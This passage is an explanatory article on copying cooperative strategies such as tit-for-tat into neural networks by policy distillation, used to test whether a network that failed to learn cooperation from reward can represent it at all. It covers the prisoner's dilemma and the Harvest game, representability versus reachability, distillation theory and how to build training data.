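# Copying a Known Cooperative Strategy into a Neural Network to Test Whether It Can Represent Cooperation

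## Networks that fail to learn cooperation, and the possible reasons

A social dilemma is a situation in which each participant does better by acting selfishly, whatever the others do, yet everyone does worse when all act selfishly than when all cooperate. Overfishing is a familiar case. Neural networks that learn to play such games from reward alone often end in mutual defection, in which every player acts selfishly and earns little. The failed run rarely shows why. The training may have gone wrong, the rewards may have encouraged the wrong behavior, or the network may have been unable to play a cooperative strategy no matter how it was trained. Researchers can test this last possibility separately by training the same network to copy a strategy with a record of cooperating.

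### The prisoner's dilemma and tit-for-tat

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect, without agreeing beforehand. With the usual payoffs, each earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator 0. Each player therefore earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but if both defect, they get 1 point each instead of the 3 they could have had by cooperating. Taking turns exploiting each other is also worse than steady cooperation, because it earns each player 5 points over two rounds instead of 6.

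In the iterated version, the same two players meet repeatedly without knowing which round is the last. A strategy is a rule that chooses the next move based on the history of moves, and defecting now can make the other player less cooperative later. The discount factor γ determines how much those later rounds matter. A point earned one round from now counts as γ points today, and a point earned two rounds from now counts as γ² points. At γ = 0 only the present round matters, while at γ near 1 even distant rounds count almost in full.

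The best-known cooperative strategy for this game is tit-for-tat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* defines it as cooperating on the first round and then imitating the opponent's previous move. Robert Axelrod, a political scientist who organised computer tournaments for the game, recounts on his *Complexity of Cooperation Web Site* that tit-for-tat was the simplest entry in the first tournament and won it, then won a larger one with 62 entries. Tit-for-tat is also convenient to copy because it depends only on the other player's last move and prescribes exactly one move for every possible history.

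### A harvesting game

Outside such simple games, cooperation is seldom a single move. A fishing fleet, for example, cooperates by fishing moderately over a whole season. Researchers use the term sequential social dilemma for a game that runs over many steps in a simulated space, where cooperating or defecting is a course of behaviour. The standard example is usually called Harvest, which Perolat and colleagues adapted for learning agents in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017). Agents walk around a grid and collect apples, each worth 1 point. Apples regrow only near remaining apples, so agents that strip the field cut off their own future supply.

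*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) specifies how the chance that a harvested apple regrows depends on the number of apples nearby. With three or more apples within a distance of 2, the probability is 0.025 per step, an average wait of 40 steps. It falls to 0.005 (200 steps) with two neighbours, 0.001 (1,000 steps) with one, and zero with none, so an isolated patch that loses its last apple never regrows. A lone agent has no motive to take that apple except near the end of the game, but an agent with rivals does, because a rival may take it first.

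*Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* (2020) uses a version of the game with separate patches, in which a group can harvest indefinitely if everyone leaves the last apple in each patch. The benefit of restraint depends on the layout. In a two-player version, *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) measured about 0.3 points per agent per step when both agents sometimes waited for regrowth and left each other alone, and about 0.06 when both harvested everything and stunned each other.

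However, the total harvest is not a reliable sign of restraint. Some versions give agents a beam that temporarily removes a rival from play. *Gossip Agents* (2026) describes earlier work in which learners first ruined the field and later sustained it by using the beam to limit the number of harvesters.

### Policies, weights and two kinds of training

A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every situation an agent can face. Tit-for-tat is a policy that can be stated in one sentence. A neural network computes a policy by taking in numbers that describe the situation, passing them through layers of multiplication and addition with simple non-linear steps between them, and producing one score per action.

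The designer fixes a network's architecture before training: the number and size of its layers, its inputs, and whether it carries information over from earlier steps, as a recurrent network does. Training then changes the weights, the adjustable numbers inside the architecture. Two networks with the same architecture but different weights can play entirely different strategies.

Reinforcement learning changes a network's weights by trial and error. The agent acts, collects rewards, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that earned them. Nobody tells it which action was right, and the situations it meets depend on its own moves and its partner's. Supervised imitation uses examples instead of rewards. A teacher, which may be a few lines of hand-written code, supplies its action as the correct answer for each of many situations, and the training procedure adjusts the weights until the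 network's output matches.

### Sandholm and Crites

Sandholm and Crites (1996), in *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, had reinforcement learners play the game, sometimes against tit-for-tat and sometimes against each other. All learned to play optimally against tit-for-tat, but all had difficulty against another learner. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning and Adaptive Neural Networks* (Barto, 1996), the project head's report to the US Air Force's research office, gives the details of the design.

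The learners used Q-learning, in which an agent estimates the total discounted reward that will follow each action in each situation. This estimate is called the Q-value. After every move, the agent shifts that move's Q-value towards the reward it just received plus γ times the highest Q-value in the next situation. Some agents stored their Q-values in a table. An agent that remembered one round faced four situations, since each player had either cooperated or defected, and it kept two Q-values for each situation, one per action. Other agents stored their Q-values in recurrent networks, with one network per action. These networks also received both players' last moves as input, and their feedback connections could, at least in principle, retain information from much earlier in the game.

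Each pairing played 300,000 rounds, and the results are averages over 100 games. The payoffs were the usual ones divided by ten, and γ was 0.95 in most experiments. At first the agents chose almost at random. The randomness was multiplied by 0.999 each round until it fell below a cut-off, after which an agent always took the action with the higher estimate. This formula implies that exploration stopped after roughly 6,200 rounds.

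Tit-for-tat is a useful opponent because the best reply to it can be calculated exactly. With the usual point values, cooperating forever is worth 3/(1 − γ). Alternating between defection and cooperation earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, worth 5/(1 − γ²). Defecting forever earns 5 once and 1 in every later round, worth 5 + γ/(1 − γ). Cooperation is therefore best when γ is above 2/3, alternation between 1/4 and 2/3, and permanent defection below 1/4. The table learners reproduced this pattern. Barto reports that they defected at γ from 0.05 to 0.2, alternated from 0.25 to 0.65 and cooperated from 0.7 to 0.95, in all hundred games at each setting. The recurrent networks also learned to cooperate with tit-for-tat at γ = 0.95, but took tens of thousands of rounds, compared with thousands for the tables.

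Two learners seldom developed clear cooperation with each other. Pairs of table learners did best, although some fell into lopsided cycles in which one player cooperated every time and the other defected every second round. Under the usual scoring, the defector in such a cycle averages 4 points per round and the cooperator 1.5. Two recurrent networks treated each other equally and played uncooperatively. Pairing a table learner with a network also produced poor outcomes, and any lopsided cycle favoured the table learner.

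The networks' success against tit-for-tat does not prove that they could play a reciprocal strategy because, as Barto points out, an agent can cooperate with tit-for-tat either by playing tit-for-tat itself or by cooperating unconditionally. At γ = 0.95, the rewards lead towards unconditional cooperation. Suppose the learner has just defected, so tit-for-tat is about to retaliate. Cooperating at once earns 0 now and restores a stream of rewards worth 60, for a discounted total of 57. Defecting once more before cooperating is worth 1 + 0.95 × 57, or about 55. A perfect learner would therefore learn never to retaliate, though retaliation protects tit-for-tat from exploitation. The experiment did not measure whether these networks could have expressed retaliation.

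### Four possible causes

The network may be unable to express the strategy. A network that receives only its own last move as input cannot play tit-for-tat, whatever its weights, because it never receives the opponent's move that it should copy. Too little memory or too few units can have the same effect in a harder game. This explanation cannot hold for the table learners of Sandholm and Crites, because a one-round table can represent tit-for-tat by valuing cooperation higher in the two situations where the opponent has just cooperated and defection higher in the other two. It is not very plausible for their recurrent networks either, since their inputs included the opponent's last move. In Harvest, it is harder to tell by inspection whether a network can express restraint, because the input may be a small picture of the surrounding grid and restraint depends on counting the apples in it.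 Even for the simple game, the choice of architecture is still an open question. *Opponent Modeling and Value of Information in Deep Reinforcement Learning* compares recurrent, transformer and plain feedforward networks in that game, all against hand-coded opponents.

Another possibility is that suitable weights exist but training does not find them. Several of Barto's observations fit this. Raising the learning rate, the size of each correction to the estimates, from 0.2 to 1 made two recurrent networks cooperate more, and a slower decline in exploration tended to do the same in contests between agents with different memory lengths. Neither change affects what the agents can represent. Barto suggests that the networks needed more examples than the tables and therefore a longer period of exploration. This is plausible because exploration ended after some 6,200 rounds, while a network took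 tens of thousands to master even a fixed opponent, but no experiment in the report isolates the effect. Learning is also harder when the partner is learning too, because the best reply keeps changing. Still, Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, prove that under broad conditions two Q-learners arrive at a cooperative strategy called Pavlov, which repeats its last move after a good result and switches after a bad one.

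Training may also find cooperation and then lose it. As long as two players cooperate in every round, tit-for-tat and unconditional cooperation produce the same moves and rewards, so the rewards do not keep a player ready to retaliate. If the player becomes less likely to retaliate, a partner that happens to try defecting earns 5 instead of 3, and training makes the partner more likely to defect again. A final score does not show whether this happened. Sandholm and Crites evaluated their agents on the last 100 of 300,000 rounds, where a pair that had cooperated and then collapsed would have looked the same as a pair that had never cooperated.

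Finally, the reward may not favour cooperation. With γ below 2/3, steady cooperation is not the best reply, even to tit-for-tat. Against a partner that always defects, defection is the best reply at any γ, so once both learners defect, neither can gain by switching alone. The same problem arises with the last apple in a contested patch. In these cases an agent that defects has learned its task correctly, and a larger network or a longer run would only make it defect more reliably.

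Copying a known strategy tests the first of these causes, the network's inability to express the strategy, by removing the reward and the learning partner from training. The experimenter keeps the architecture and inputs of the network that failed, collects a wide range of situations, records what tit-for-tat or a restrained harvester does in each, and trains the network to do the same. These must include situations where the teacher retaliates or holds back, because a network that always cooperates would match tit-for-tat on a record of peaceful play. If the copy behaves like its teacher in situations it did not train on, some setting of the weights plays the strategy (it is "representable", as defined in the next section), and inability to express it cannot explain why reward training failed to find it. The other three causes remain possible. A failed copy is harder to interpret, because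 imitation is also a training procedure and can fail to find a strategy that the network is able to play.

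## What it means for a network to represent a strategy, and what a copy proves

A successful copy proves that the network can represent the teacher's strategy, because it produces a setting of the weights with which the network plays that strategy. How much this proves depends on how closely the copy must match the teacher, and in which situations.

### Representable and reachable

*Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) defines a strategy for the iterated prisoner's dilemma as a map from the history of both players' moves to a probability of cooperating next. The definition carries over to Harvest if we replace that history with a situation s, meaning everything an agent has observed so far, and the output with a probability for each available action. In situation s, the teacher takes action a with probability τ(a | s), and a network with weights θ takes it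 with probability π(a | s; θ).

A common measure of the distance between the two in one situation is the total variation distance, which is half the sum, over all actions, of the differences in probability:

d(s; θ) = ½ Σ |π(a | s; θ) − τ(a | s)|

The distance d is 0 if student and teacher behave identically and 1 if they never choose the same action. For a deterministic teacher such as tit-for-tat, d is the probability that the network chooses a different action.

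Now let D be a distribution of situations, meaning a set of situations together with how often each occurs. A strategy is representable by an architecture, to within an error ε on D, if at least one setting of the weights θ satisfies

average of d(s; θ) over situations s drawn from D ≤ ε.

The architecture's capacity is the set of all strategies that pass this test. The result depends on both D and ε, so both need to be stated. Suppose the opponent has just defected in only 2% of the situations in D. A network that always cooperates then has an average distance of 0.02 from tit-for-tat, so it would count as a copy at ε = 0.05. If the opponent has just defected in half the situations, the same network has a distance of 0.5 and fails.

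*Why Code, Why Now* (Zhao, 2026) gives a stricter definition for functions with yes-or-no answers, calling a function expressible within a class if some member of the class gives the right answer on every input. Zhao adds that this definition is informative only if the class is restricted, because every function is expressible within the class of all functions. For the same reason, the question "can a neural network cooperate?" can be tested only for a named architecture and a named strategy.

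Reachability depends on training as well as architecture. A training run starts from random weights and applies an algorithm, with particular settings, to experience from an environment. In a social dilemma, that environment includes the rewards and the other players. The final weights differ from run to run, so a strategy counts as reachable if they meet the condition above with at least a stated probability, such as one in ten. Changing only the learning rate or the partner can make a strategy reachable or unreachable.

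If training finds a strategy, the network can represent it, because the trained weights do so. But a network may also be able to represent a strategy that training doesn't find. *Constructive Bounds for the Topological Expressivity of Neural Networks* (2026) proves that networks exist whose output has any desired number of holes and connected pieces, but warns that gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights step by step to reduce error, may not consistently find them. *Differentiable Horn Programs* (2026) qualifies a proof about networks that apply logical rules in the same way, stating that expressivity is necessary for learnability but not sufficient.

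### A single unit that plays tit-for-tat

The smallest useful example has one logistic unit, which turns a number into a probability. Its input x is +1 if the opponent cooperated in the last round, or if this is the first round, and −1 if the opponent defected. It has one weight w and a constant b, called the bias, and it cooperates with probability

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(wx + b))).

Suppose b is 0 and w is ln 99, about 4.6. When x = +1, exp(−w) is 1/99 and p is 0.99. When x = −1, exp(w) is 99 and p is 0.01. In every situation, the unit therefore makes the same move as tit-for-tat with probability 0.99, so this architecture can represent tit-for-tat to within ε = 0.01 on any distribution D.

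*Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (Glynatsi, Nowak and Hilbe, 2024) describes a strategy that depends only on the co-player's last move as a pair of probabilities, of cooperating after cooperation and of cooperating after defection. Tit-for-tat is (1, 0), and the unit plays (0.99, 0.01). No finite weight gives exactly (1, 0), because the logistic function never reaches 0 or 1. This is one reason the definition allows an error. A large enough weight can make the error as small as one likes. For example, a weight of ln 999, about 6.9, gives 99.9% fidelity.

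Imitation easily finds these weights, so the network can learn tit-for-tat as well as represent it. If the opponent cooperates and defects equally often in the training data, gradient descent on the standard loss for yes-or-no predictions, starting from zero weights with a learning rate of 1, reaches 99% fidelity in about a hundred steps.

A small error per move can matter over a long game. Suppose two of these units play each other, and let c be the probability that a player cooperates in a given round. In the next round, that probability is 0.99c + 0.01(1 − c), or 0.01 + 0.98c. Starting from 0.99, it falls to about 0.75 after 34 rounds and settles at 0.5, where all four outcomes are equally likely and each player averages 2.25 points instead of 3. One accidental defection starts a chain of retaliation that only another accident can end. If each unit always takes its more probable action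 instead of drawing at random, the accidents disappear, and a unit with any positive weight plays tit-for-tat exactly. The description of the student should therefore include the rule for turning the network's output into a move, and a small average distance from tit-for-tat does not by itself guarantee a high self-play score.

### Inputs, layers and memory

Suppose the network receives only its own last move and has no memory. After a round in which it cooperated, tit-for-tat requires it to cooperate if the opponent also cooperated and to defect otherwise. The network receives the same input in both cases, so it must cooperate with the same probability q in both. Its distance from tit-for-tat is 1 − q in the first case and q in the second, which add up to 1 for any q. The same holds after a round in which it defected. If the four possible outcomes of a round are equally common in D, the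 average distance is therefore 0.5, regardless of the network's weights or number of layers. Whether a memory of its own earlier moves would help depends on the opponent. If the opponent plays tit-for-tat, the opponent's last move is the same as the network's move two rounds ago, so a network that remembers that move has the information it needs to play tit-for-tat. If the opponent cooperates or defects at random with equal probability, the network's own moves provide no information about the opponent's, and the average distance stays at 0.5.

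A network with no memory that receives only its own last move can earn as much against tit-for-tat as any other player. Glynatsi and colleagues prove that, in a very long game without discounting, a player facing an opponent who reacts only to the player's last n moves has a best reply that depends only on those same n moves. Always cooperating is one such reply to tit-for-tat, so a network can score highly against tit-for-tat without being able to play it.

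The network can play tit-for-tat without receiving the opponent's move directly if it gets one extra input based on its own last payoff. With the usual payoffs, a player who scored 3 or 5 faced a cooperator, and a player who scored 0 or 1 faced a defector. Suppose the extra input to the logistic unit is the last payoff minus 2, with 1 as the input for the first round, and the weight stays at ln 99. The network then cooperates with a probability of at least 0.99 after a payoff of 3 or 5 and at most 0.01 after 0 or 1. Researchers who copy a strategy into a network to explain an earlier failure must therefore keep the inputs exactly as they were, because an addition that seems harmless can create the ability they are testing for.

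A network can receive the right inputs and still be unable to represent a strategy. Pavlov cooperates when both players made the same move in the last round and defects when they made different moves. Consider a single logistic unit that receives both moves, coded as +1 for cooperation and −1 for defection, with weights u and v and bias b. To favour cooperation after mutual cooperation, it needs u + v + b to be positive, and to favour it after mutual defection, it needs −u − v + b to be positive. Adding these shows that b must be positive. To favour defection after mismatched moves, it needs u − v + b and −u + v + b to be negative, and adding these shows that b must be negative. No weights and bias can therefore satisfy all four conditions. Adding a hidden layer, which computes intermediate results between input and output, makes it possible to represent Pavlov. The single unit can represent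 tit-for-tat but not Pavlov, so a successful copy of one cooperative strategy does not show that a network can represent another.

A network may also be unable to represent a strategy because it lacks memory. Tit-for-two-tats defects only after the opponent defects twice in a row, so a network that receives one round at a time must remember the opponent's previous move. A recurrent network can do this, while a feedforward network can represent the strategy if it receives the last two rounds together.

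### Matrix games and spatial games

In matrix games, whose payoffs fit into a small table like that of the prisoner's dilemma, researchers can often work out by hand whether a network can represent a strategy. A deterministic strategy that remembers one round needs a first move and a reply to each of four outcomes. *Intelligent tit-for-tat in the iterated prisoner's dilemma game* (2008) codes it as five letters, each C or D, which makes 32 possible strategies. Ignoring the first move, there are 16 possible sets of replies. A single logistic unit that receives both players' last moves can play 14 of them, all except Pavlov and the strategy that always gives the opposite reply to Pavlov's.

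Slightly larger networks have more capacity than simple strategies like tit-for-tat need. *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017) reports that a network with five units in its inner layer played quite well in tournaments, although it received 17 hand-designed features of the history, including the opponent's last two moves and running totals of cooperation. A small recurrent network in *Dynamics of Internal Models in Game Players* learned to reproduce tit-for-tat perfectly. In *Capacity and Trainability in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Collins, Sohl-Dickstein and Sussillo (2016) found that recurrent networks can store about five bits per weight and remember about one real number from past input per hidden unit. The comparison is rough because they used other tasks, but picking one of 32 strategies takes only five bits, and tit-for-tat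 needs to remember only one bit. They also found that the common recurrent designs have similar capacities but differ much more in how easily they train.

Copying tit-for-tat into a network that receives the opponent's last move therefore proves little. The designer could have worked out beforehand that such a network can represent the strategy, so a failed copy would suggest a bug or a badly chosen training setting.

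A harvesting game is harder to work out on paper. A 5 × 5 window has 2²⁵, or about 34 million, possible arrangements of apples, before counting walls, rivals and the direction the agent faces. Parts of a restrained strategy are simple. One unit with equal weights on the cells around a fixed spot can count the apples there, and a threshold on that count could make the agent leave the last one alone. But the complete strategy must apply the count to whichever apple the agent is about to step on, find a path to a different one, and perhaps remember a patch that is now out of view. Copying the strategy into a given network can show whether that network can do all of this at once.

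The missing-input problem can also arise here by accident. In the Melting Pot version of the game, regrowth depends on the apples within a distance of 2. If the agent sees only the cells in front of it, some of those apples may be outside its view. A hand-written teacher that reads the full map would then base its decisions on information the student never receives, and no weights could reproduce all of those decisions. A fair test gives the teacher only what the student receives, or at least checks that the student's observations determine the teacher's choice.

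### Why copying can be much easier than learning

*Towards a theory of model distillation* (Boix-Adserà, 2024) gives a formal account of copying, called PAC-distillation. It builds on PAC-learning ("probably approximately correct" learning), a standard theory of learning from examples. In PAC-learning, the learner tries to approximate an unknown function f from a class F. It receives n inputs drawn from an unknown distribution D, each input x with its correct answer f(x), and must return a function g from a class G. The error is the probability that g and f disagree on a new input from D. The learner succeeds if, for every f in F and every D, the error is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

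PAC-distillation differs from PAC-learning only in that the procedure also receives f itself, such as the weights if f is a neural network or the few lines of code if f is tit-for-tat. Only D remains unknown. Distillation is never harder than learning, because anyone who has f can compute the answers and then run a learning algorithm. It is trivial if F and G are the same class, since the procedure can return f. The difficulty lies in translating f into a different form, such as turning a program into a set of weights.

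Being able to query the teacher sometimes makes it far easier to copy. A junta is a function of many bits that depends on only k of them. Tit-for-tat is a junta with k = 1, because given a record of the last 100 rounds, which is 200 bits, it uses only the opponent's last move. Researchers conjecture that learning a junta on d bits from noisy examples takes on the order of dᵏ operations, which is about 10²³ for d = 200 and k = 10. Someone who can query the teacher can start with two inputs that produce different outputs and repeatedly halve the set of bits on which the inputs differ, keeping the outputs different. About eight queries isolate one bit that matters among 200. Boix-Adserà uses an earlier result of this kind to show that the whole junta can be recovered with a number of queries proportional to k log d + 2ᵏ log(1/δ), which is a few thousand in this example, ignoring constant factors.

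His main new result uses the internal activity of a teacher network that has learned a decision tree, a flow chart of yes-or-no questions about the input. If that activity encodes the tree's steps linearly, an algorithm can extract the tree in time that grows polynomially with the number of input bits d and with 2ʳ, where r is the tree's depth. Learning the tree from random examples is conjectured to take much longer, around dʳ. In experiments on trees of depth 5 with 100 input bits, the algorithm recovered four of five trees essentially perfectly and matched the fifth on 97% of inputs, after trying about 0.02% of the candidate steps. The algorithm does not carry over to copying tit-for-tat into a network, because it copies in the other direction, from a network into a simple rule. Le and Weber (2026), in *Towards Distillation Guarantees under Algorithmic Alignment for Combinatorial Optimization*,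 extend it to student networks whose architecture mirrors the steps of the algorithm they copy, but their method is efficient only for graphs of a fixed size and a few rounds of computation.

Boix-Adserà's results on the amount of data apply in either direction. If the number of possible inputs is finite and F can be distilled into G to any desired accuracy, then every function in F is already in G, and distillation needs no samples. Setting the logistic unit's weight to ln 99 by hand was close to this, since it required the rule and no recorded play. If the set of inputs is infinite but countable, log(1/δ)/ε samples are enough to identify a suitable copy, however large the two classes are. For an error ε of 1% and a confidence 1 − δ of 95%, that is 300 samples. The theorem does not give an efficient way to compute the copy from them. If G contains no function close to f, more data will not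 produce a good copy.

Policy distillation, as usually practised, lies somewhere between the two theories. The experimenter has the teacher's code and can query it about any situation, but gradient descent uses only the answers, so it can still run into the obstacles of ordinary learning. The standard example is parity, the task of deciding whether a hidden subset of the input bits contains an odd number of ones. (Pavlov is a parity rule on two bits, since it cooperates when the number of defections in the last round is even.) *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2026) notes that networks whose size is proportional to the number of bits can represent parity perfectly, but gradient descent cannot learn it efficiently. Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so averages over the data barely distinguish one hidden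 subset from another. More information from the teacher can help. For parities that depend on a few bits, *Progressive distillation induces an implicit curriculum* (2024) proves that a student needs fewer samples if it also learns from an earlier, half-trained version of the teacher, and *Efficient Knowledge Distillation via Curriculum Extraction* (2025) achieves a similar reduction by using the teacher's internal layers.

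Learning from reward can be harder than either. Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, construct a game shaped like a branching tree. The agent turns left or right at each level, and only one end point gives a reward. A single number per level, whose sign gives the turn, is enough to represent the best policy. With 20 turns there are 1,048,576 end points, and a learner guided only by reward must in effect search them, even if it knows the layout of the tree. One demonstration by an expert reveals the route. They prove that, for games of this kind, the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with the length of the game for reinforcement learning, but only polynomially for behavioural cloning. *Provably Efficient Imitation Learning from Observation Alone* (2019) proves a similar gap for a learner that sees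 where the expert goes but isn't told which actions the expert takes.

Both proofs rely on games designed to be hard. The prisoner's dilemma and Harvest give rewards during play, so the exponential figures do not apply to them directly. The proofs do show that how easily a network can copy a strategy is a poor guide to how easily it can learn one from reward. A demonstration removes the need to search for good behaviour, and in a social dilemma, partners who are learning at the same time further complicate that search.

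### What follows from a copy

The experimenter takes the architecture that failed under reward training, trains it to imitate the teacher, and obtains weights θ. The experimenter then compares the network's choices with the teacher's in situations from D that were not used in training. If the true rate of disagreement were above 1%, the chance of finding no disagreements in 300 such situations would be less than 5%. Finding none is therefore good evidence that at least one setting of the weights plays the strategy on D to within 1%, and against the claim that no setting does. The argument doesn't depend on how the experimenter found θ, so weights set by hand would serve equally well.

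This conclusion covers only the situations in D. If D comes from games between cooperative players, it may contain few of the states that a greedy rival creates, such as a field with almost no apples left, and the network may be unable to follow the teacher in those states.

A successful copy does not prove that reward training would find θ, for the reasons just given, or that it would stay at θ if it started there. It also does not prove that the reward favours the strategy. Copying uses neither the payoffs nor the discount factor, so a network can copy tit-for-tat just as well when the discount factor is too low to make cooperation worthwhile.

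A copy tests only the network that chooses actions, but many reinforcement learning systems also train a value network, which estimates future reward and guides the first network's training. *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning* (Feng and Zhong, 2023) constructs decision problems in which networks with a fixed number of layers and moderate width can represent the best policy but not its value. The expected reward in these problems depends on the output of an entire logical circuit, while choosing each action requires only a simple calculation. An agent could therefore have enough capacity to act cooperatively and still receive poor guidance from a value network that is too small for its task.

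A student can also match few of the expert's actions and still perform well. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) describes problems in which an expert's values are much simpler than its policy, for example because the expert chooses arbitrarily between equally good actions. A hand-written harvester might always take the left of two equivalent apples. A student that cannot reproduce this habit will match fewer of the harvester's actions but collect just as many apples. In the paper's experiments with students smaller than the expert, a method that learned values while consulting the expert outperformed methods that copied actions directly. A poor match in actions is therefore weaker evidence against a student than it appears, unless the mismatches affect the outcome.

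Q-learners, such as the recurrent networks of Sandholm and Crites, have no separate policy network, only a reward estimate for each action. To copy tit-for-tat, such a network only has to rank cooperation first after the opponent cooperates and defection first after the opponent defects. The estimates can still be far from the actual rewards. A successful copy would therefore show that the network can rank the actions correctly, but not that it can predict their rewards accurately.

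A failed copy proves much less than a successful one, because suitable weights may exist even if every attempt to find them fails. Showing that a network cannot represent a strategy requires an argument that covers all possible weights, like the arguments for the missing input and for Pavlov. The table also includes what researchers learn if they then continue training the copy by reward.

| Copy | Later training by reward | What one may conclude | What remains open |
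|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Not run | Some weights play the strategy on the tested situations, so incapacity of the policy network does not explain the original failure there | Whether reward training can find or keep the strategy, whether the reward favours it, and whether a separate value network is large enough |
| Succeeds | Keeps the strategy | The strategy is also stable under this training, with these partners and for this length of run. If the same training still fails from random weights, the starting point makes the difference | Whether the reward favours the strategy or merely exerts no pressure against it |
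| Succeeds | Loses the strategy | The strategy is representable but not stable under this training | Whether the reward favours something else, the value estimates were wrong, or the updates were too large or too noisy |
| Fails | Not run, or leaves the partial copy as it was | Nothing about capacity, unless a separate argument rules out all weights | Whether the network lacks capacity or the imitation procedure failed |
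| Fails | Loses the partial copy | The partial copy is not stable under this training | Whether the teacher's full strategy would have been stable, since the network never played it |
| Fails | Arrives at the teacher's strategy | The network had the capacity all along, and the imitation procedure was at fault | Whether reward training would also succeed from random weights |

The rows on later training give a fair comparison only if the researchers use the same algorithm, rewards and partners as in the run that originally failed. For instance, if a copied strategy survives training at a lower learning rate, the lower rate may be the reason. Repeating the original training from random weights at that rate would show whether the copied starting point was needed.

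## How to copy a cooperative strategy into a network and judge the copy

Policy distillation is supervised training of a student network to match a teacher's actions or action probabilities. Researchers call it behavioural cloning when the student learns only from recorded play, without the teacher's answers for situations the student itself reaches. *Policy Distillation* (Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo et al., 2015) copied networks that had learned Atari games from reward into untrained networks. The students trained on stored screen images from the teachers' play, paired with the teachers' outputs. Over ten games, students with a quarter of the teacher's weights scored higher than their teachers, students with about a fifteenth scored the same, and the smallest, with 4%, reached 84% of the teachers' scores.

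Rusu and colleagues also cite an earlier finding that smaller networks do considerably worse when they learn these games from reward. A capacity test is meant to detect the same pattern, where a network can represent a policy that it does not learn from reward. The comparison here is loose because the small reward-trained networks came from a different study. In a social dilemma, the experimenter can make the comparison strict by copying the cooperative strategy into exactly the network that failed to learn it.

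### The teacher and the student

A hand-written teacher should have a documented record of cooperating. For the iterated prisoner's dilemma, the open-source Python library Axelrod contains over 200 strategies, with tests that check their behaviour. *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* used the library for a tournament of 176 strategies and left out any that defect on the last round, because players were not supposed to know the length of a match. Strategies that depend on when the game ends should also be excluded as teachers if the student doesn't have that information, because it cannot copy them.

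The expert that performs best at a task is not always the best one to copy. In *To Distill or Decide?*, Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025) copied experts that saw the complete state of a simulated walking body into students that saw only the last few images. They added random noise to the body's motors and found that experts trained with more noise than the task contained gave better copies than the expert trained with the task's own noise level. Their explanation is that training with more noise makes an expert smoother, meaning that it acts similarly in similar states, so a student performs less badly when it cannot tell two states apart. A harvesting rule that changes its action because of one distant apple may be hard to copy for the same reason.

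The student leaves less room for choice. Policy distillation in general allows a student smaller than, equal to or larger than the teacher, as *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes, but a capacity test needs the layers, inputs and memory of the agent that failed, and the same rule for turning outputs into moves. If that agent was a Q-learner, the experimenter can turn its reward estimates q into probabilities with the softmax function,

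π(a | s; θ) = exp(q_a) / Σ_b exp(q_b),

and train on those, which leaves the architecture unchanged. A recurrent student has to receive whole games in their original order, because its memory of earlier rounds is part of what the experimenter is testing. A feedforward student can receive single situations in any order.

### Situations that include defection

A student can match tit-for-tat on a record of peaceful play by always cooperating or, if it receives its own last move, by repeating that move. Repeating works because both players' last moves are the same. Neither kind of student would retaliate against a defector.

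Tang, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning*, prove that leaving other agents' deviations out of the data can do harm that grows in proportion to the length of the game. They study a student coordinator that learns from an expert how to recommend actions to several agents, much as a navigation app recommends routes to drivers. In their example, the student recommends exactly what the expert does in every state that occurs while all agents comply. One agent then deviates and reaches a state that even unlimited demonstrations would not contain. The expert's recommendations there would make the deviation unprofitable, but the student's may not. Tang and colleagues propose using either demonstrations that cover the missing states or an expert whom the student can ask about them, and a hand-written teacher makes both easy to provide.

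In the prisoner's dilemma, the experimenter can have the teacher play constant defectors, random players with different rates of cooperation, and a selection from the library, and keep some opponents for testing. Flipping some moves at random also helps, and the library's noisy tournament flips 5% of them. For a student that remembers one round, the four outcomes of that round should appear about equally often. In a harvesting game, the experimenter can start some games in half-harvested fields and add rivals that take everything.

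These mistakes should affect the moves played but not the training labels. If a random flip makes tit-for-tat defect, the training data should still record the move that tit-for-tat prescribes. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) consider a student that is trained only on a noisy teacher's actual moves but has to match the noise-free teacher. In the worst case, the number of recorded games it needs grows exponentially with their length. For a noise rate η and T rounds, the factor is on the order of (1 − η)^−T, or about 170 for 5% noise over 100 rounds. If the student can query the noisy teacher in situations that it reaches itself, the growth is only polynomial. Tit-for-tat has so few distinct situations that a majority vote over the recorded moves in each one would remove the noise, but a harvesting rule faces too many different fields for this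 to work.

Researchers disagree somewhat on who should generate the situations. *DisCoRL* (2019), which combined policies for three robot tasks in one network, found that students trained on recordings of the teachers' play alone came close to the teachers' performance, while data from a "grid walker" produced unstable or poor students. *Distilling Policy Distillation* (Czarnecki, Pascanu and colleagues, 2019) compared three sources of data in 1,000 randomly generated grid worlds. The student matched the teacher's score fastest when the student chose the moves and the teacher only supplied the answers. This took about a third as many training steps as when the teacher chose the moves, and about a tenth as many as when all states were equally likely. Sampling all states equally eventually gave the best match over the whole world, but it does not scale to large games.

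Czarnecki and colleagues point out that a nearly deterministic teacher visits only a small part of the world, and tit-for-tat's peaceful games have this problem. Their students were tables, so the exact ratios may not hold for networks. The teachers' own play was enough in *DisCoRL*, probably because the robots had no partner who could defect. For a one-round matrix strategy, sampling every state equally takes little compute and covers every case. For Harvest, a mixture of teacher play, student play and deliberately damaged fields seems better.

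### The loss
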